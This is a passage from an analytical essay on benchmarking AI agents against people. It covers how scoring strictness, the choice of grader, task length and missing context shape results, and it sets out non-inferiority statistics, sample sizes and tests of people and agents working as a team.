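| OSWorld 2.0 | About 36% | 1.6 hours | Often a lot | All of about 27 checkpoints | Mixed | Mostly scripts |
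| Agents' Last Exam | 25.7% | Up to weeks | Some | Full marks | Specialist | Mostly scripts |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | 11.5 hours | Some, with no questions allowed | A client would accept it | Specialist | People |

The OSWorld 2.0 result comes from Anthropic's modified version of the tasks, so it may be several points too high. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5 at 48.7% on Agents' Last Exam, a test by Sun and colleagues, but the test's archived leaderboard shows that this score includes partial credit. Fable 5 fully completed 25.7% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.3% with partial credit, fully completed 34.2%.

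Fable 5 also did only part of this work itself. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards flagged about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. In that early run, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks with a handover, so the safeguards probably lowered its score by only a few points. They seem to make no difference on OSWorld, where the version without these safeguards scored 85.0%.

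The tests in the table get harder from top to bottom in nearly every column. With four results and five differences between the tests, almost any explanation would fit. Comparisons within a single test give better evidence because fewer things change at once.

### Strictness and grading

The effect of strictness is the easiest to isolate, because several tests score the same runs in two ways.

| Test and model | Completed in full | With partial credit |
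|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 | 16.9% | 92.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5 | About 36% | 72.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 | 25.7% | 48.7% |

The Legal Agent Benchmark, made by the legal software company Harvey, has the largest gap between criteria met and tasks completed. Its instructions are short, like a partner's requests to a junior lawyer, and a typical task has 56 criteria. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 16.9% of the tasks. If it had missed each criterion independently 8% of the time, it would have completed fewer than 1% of the tasks (0.92<sup>56</sup> ≈ 0.009), so the misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

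Fable 5 scores 60 points lower on Agents' Last Exam than on OSWorld if only finished tasks count, and 37 points lower with partial credit on Agents' Last Exam. Stricter scoring could therefore account for up to 23 of the 60 points. The true share is probably a little smaller, since partial credit would raise the OSWorld score too.

The grader's effect on scores is also fairly easy to isolate. The Center for AI Safety had people and an automatic judge grade the same work on the Remote Labor Index, and the judge's scores were 2.3 to 2.9 times as high as the people's. The center didn't publish the judge's score for Fable 5, but the same ratios would raise its human-graded score from 15.8% to between 36% and 46%, at least as high as its result on OSWorld 2.0. Scripts that compare files with a reference may make fewer mistakes than this judge, so the calculation doesn't show how Fable 5 would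 score on the Remote Labor Index if scripts graded it, but it does show that we can't rank two tests by difficulty from their scores alone when they use different kinds of grader.

### Length, context and skill

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but not in the Remote Labor Index. They also fail most of OSWorld 2.0's shorter tasks, so task length probably isn't the main reason they score lower on it than on the original OSWorld.

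GDPval's tasks are also long and specialised, but GPT-5.5 usually matched or beat the professionals on them. A model can therefore score well on such tasks, at least when the instructions are complete and its work is judged against a person's.

Missing context is hard to separate from length, because longer tasks tend to have more information to find. *OSWORLD 2.0* labels each task with up to ten kinds of difficulty. In 43 of the 108 tasks, the agent has to infer something missing from the request, and in 39 it has to resolve conflicting information. Agents did worst when they had to recover hidden facts or keep them up to date. But the tasks have 290 labels in total, almost three each, so a failure on a task with hidden information could easily have another cause.

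Two experiments changed only the amount of context. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval with shortened instructions, but Xuan's coding agents did not complete a larger share of their assignments when given all the requirements from the start. Neither experiment tested Fable 5.

It is almost impossible to tell from these tests how much the need for specialist skill affects agents' results, because the specialist tasks on Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index are also long, and both tests accept only finished work. To isolate skill, researchers could give an agent the same task with and without an expert's plan. A large difference would mean that the agent mainly lacked knowledge of the field, while a small one would suggest that it had trouble carrying out the work.

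### Rising scores and missing people

Scores have risen quickly on all four tests, but changes to the tests explain some of the rise. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%, up from 34.2% on the first version. On OSWorld 2.0, Snorkel AI now lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%, up from 31.4% in its earlier run. Neither model changed, so the extra points must come from the tasks, the grading or the settings.

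Evaluations repeat tasks with people much less often than with agents. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build AI applications, is a partial exception because it had two people attempt each task. They worked under conditions close to the agent's, with a soft limit of four hours. They could question the same simulated business user, and their work was evaluated the same way. But two people per task are too few to show how much people vary, and the participants were not a random sample of users.

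### A fairer test, step by step

A test of whether agents use a computer as well as an average person could work like this:

1. Name the population. If the question is about office work, this could be adults who use a computer every day at work. Recruit them at random and pay them enough to take the tasks seriously.
2. Collect tasks from logs or diaries of what these people do on their computers, and weight the tasks by how often they come up.
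3. Give people and agents the same instructions, files, deadline and help. People should be able to search the web, since the agents have learned from the same manuals and forums.
4. Have several people attempt each task, each only once, and run the agent several times.
5. Have graders judge the finished work without knowing who or what produced it. Other reviewers can check the recordings for broken rules.
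6. Record how bad each error is, how long the work took and what it cost, including the time someone would need to check it.
7. Keep the tasks private until the test is over.
8. Before the first attempt, publish how much worse than people the agent may be and still count as matching them. Fix the harness and the method of analysis at the same time.

Collecting realistic tasks may be the hardest part of building a fair test. OSWorld 2.0 tried questionnaires that asked people to describe a task and supply the files. Few of the tasks were usable, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. Logs of computer use don't depend on people's descriptions, but they contain private messages and documents that researchers would have to replace with realistic substitutes.

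The choice of weights can also reverse the result. Suppose an office worker does two kinds of task, with these invented success rates:

| Task | Times a week | Minutes each | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or file a message | 80 | 2 | 95% | 90% |
| Prepare a report | 4 | 120 | 40% | 85% |
| Average weighted by frequency | | | 92% | 90% |
| Average weighted by time | | | 54% | 86% |

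Weighting tasks by how often people do them shows how often an ordinary request would succeed, which is closest to what people mean by using a computer well. Weighting them by how long people spend on them shows how much of the working day an agent could take over. A good test would include both scores, with one chosen in advance as the main result.

Keeping test questions private can conflict with model developers' rules. Anthropic required anyone using Fable 5 to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, refused to run its private questions on those terms. Agents' Last Exam limits the damage from leaks by replacing some of its public tasks about every six months and using unpublished tasks for its official ranking.

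Good reporting would let outsiders check these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe how they got people to perform at their best, and to say in advance what result would prove their conclusion wrong. It also asks which safeguards were active, because these can greatly change a result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as wrong.

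No established standard covers all of this for agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, but leaves out agent testing because good practice there has only recently begun to develop. According to the paper, most of the recommendations will probably apply to agents too.

### Testing whether an agent is no worse

An ordinary significance test checks whether two scores differ. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) notes that such a test "cannot show that two groups are the same." If it finds no difference, the scores may be equal, or the test may have been too small to detect one.

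A non-inferiority test asks whether the agent is worse by more than a stated margin. *Humans vs. Machines* uses one to compare agents with top human performers at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. For success rates, let *D* be the agent's rate minus the human rate, and let Δ be the margin. The test starts from the assumption that

*D* ≤ −Δ,

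and the agent passes if the data make this implausible. In practice, with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the whole 95% interval for *D* has to lie above −Δ.

With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +4 would pass. An interval from −8 to +2 would be inconclusive, and one from −15 to −6 would show that the agent is worse by more than the margin. A user who gives the agent 20 tasks a week could read the margin as at most one extra failure a week.

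Some early claims about OSWorld look better under this test. GPT-5.4's lead over the students had an interval from −3.7 to +9.0 points, which is too wide to show that it had surpassed them. But with a 5-point margin, it would have passed as no worse. With a 3-point margin it would have failed, which is why researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. (The students also took an older version of the test.)

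The margin should come from what users would tolerate. *Operon-S1* (2026), a paper on biomedical agents, instead bases its margin on how much the baseline's score varies between runs. With five runs, the margin is 1.25 times that variation. This is easy to calculate, but it makes the test more lenient when the baseline's score varies more.

Careless grading also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose people complete 80% of the tasks and the agent completes 74%, a gap of 6 points. If the grader reverses 10% of all verdicts at random, the scores become 74% and 69.2%, and the gap shrinks to 4.8 points. In a large enough test, an agent that should fail a 5-point margin could then pass. Bored or badly paid participants would also narrow the gap, by lowering the human score.

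### Why it takes about 1,000 attempts

The number of attempts needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>0.975</sub> + *z*<sub>0.80</sub>)² × [*p<sub>a</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*) + *p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*)] / Δ²,

where *p<sub>a</sub>* and *p<sub>h</sub>* are the true success rates of the agent and people, which the formula assumes are about equal. The value 1.96 for *z*<sub>0.975</sub> keeps the chance of wrongly passing an agent that is worse by the full margin at 2.5%. The value 0.84 for *z*<sub>0.80</sub> gives an agent that is exactly as good as people an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. If both groups succeed 80% of the time and the margin is 5 points:

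- (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85
- 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
- *n* = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.05² ≈ 1,005

The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the margin. A 10-point margin requires only about 250 attempts per group, while a 2-point margin requires about 6,300. The test can also be smaller if the agent is better. With a true success rate of 85%, about 230 attempts per group would be enough to show that the agent isn't more than 5 points worse.

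These numbers assume that every attempt is independent. If each person does several tasks, a skilled person raises several results at once, so each extra attempt adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. With five tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the human group needs about 1,400 attempts by 280 people.

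Repeated runs of the same task cause the same problem. GPT-6 Astra's five runs of 50 OSWorld tasks had almost identical results each time, so the 250 runs give little more information about its average success rate than 50 would. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on agents that have to follow set policies, had 90 pairs of runs but only 15 different tasks. Four of its six comparisons failed a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin because the intervals were too wide, so these failures aren't evidence that the new method was worse. Two comparisons with the same model setup gave a loss of 13 points and a gain of 13.

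Collecting 1,000 human attempts at two-minute tasks would take about 33 hours of work, plus recruitment and grading. The same number of attempts at tasks as long as those on OSWorld 2.0 would take about 1,600 hours and cost around $72,000 at $45 an hour, which is a lot for a university group.

An agent that made no severe errors in 1,000 independent attempts could still have a true severe-error rate as high as about one in 330. An employer with thousands of tasks a week would therefore want a separate, much larger test for such errors.

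### Measuring people and agents together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a contest between people and agents is the wrong test, because benchmarks influence what developers build. In their view, if tests reward agents for working alone, developers will build replacements for people and neglect skills such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues want researchers to measure how much better a person does with an AI, including whether the person learns anything, stays in control and trusts the AI only when it deserves trust.

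Testing people and agents as a team is also useful in practice, because much AI use is already collaborative. Kulveit and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that classified 52% of tasks as ones where the AI helped a person do the work instead of doing it for them. An agent's own success rate doesn't determine how well such a team does. Suppose a person and an agent each complete 80% of tasks, and the person redoes any task they notice the agent got wrong. If the person notices every failure and still has an 80% chance of fixing each one, the team completes 96% of tasks (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). If the person notices none, the team completes 80%, the same as either alone.

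Teams of people and AI can also do worse than expected. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which making a model more accurate on its own made the team less valuable, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong. In another study, experts who let a language model write the first draft produced worse work, while non-experts who used one for feedback came closer to expert quality.

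*AppSci-Bench* allowed its human participants to use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, so it tested something like a team of a person and an AI. The agent based on the same model did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them. This suggests that a person still adds something, although comparing the better of two people with the agent's average favours the people.

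The main objection to team tests is the cost of recruiting people every time a model changes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing models alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only when a product is close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably don't reproduce real people's fatigue, biases and variety. They also want to keep solo tests, because these measure something different.

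The solo comparison is the right test of whether agents use a computer as well as an average person. An employer needs both that comparison and the test for severe errors before leaving an agent unsupervised. People deciding whether to use an agent in their own work would learn more from a trial that randomly assigns some participants to work alone and others to work with the agent. An agent that does worse than people in the solo comparison could still save them time if its mistakes are easy to spot.
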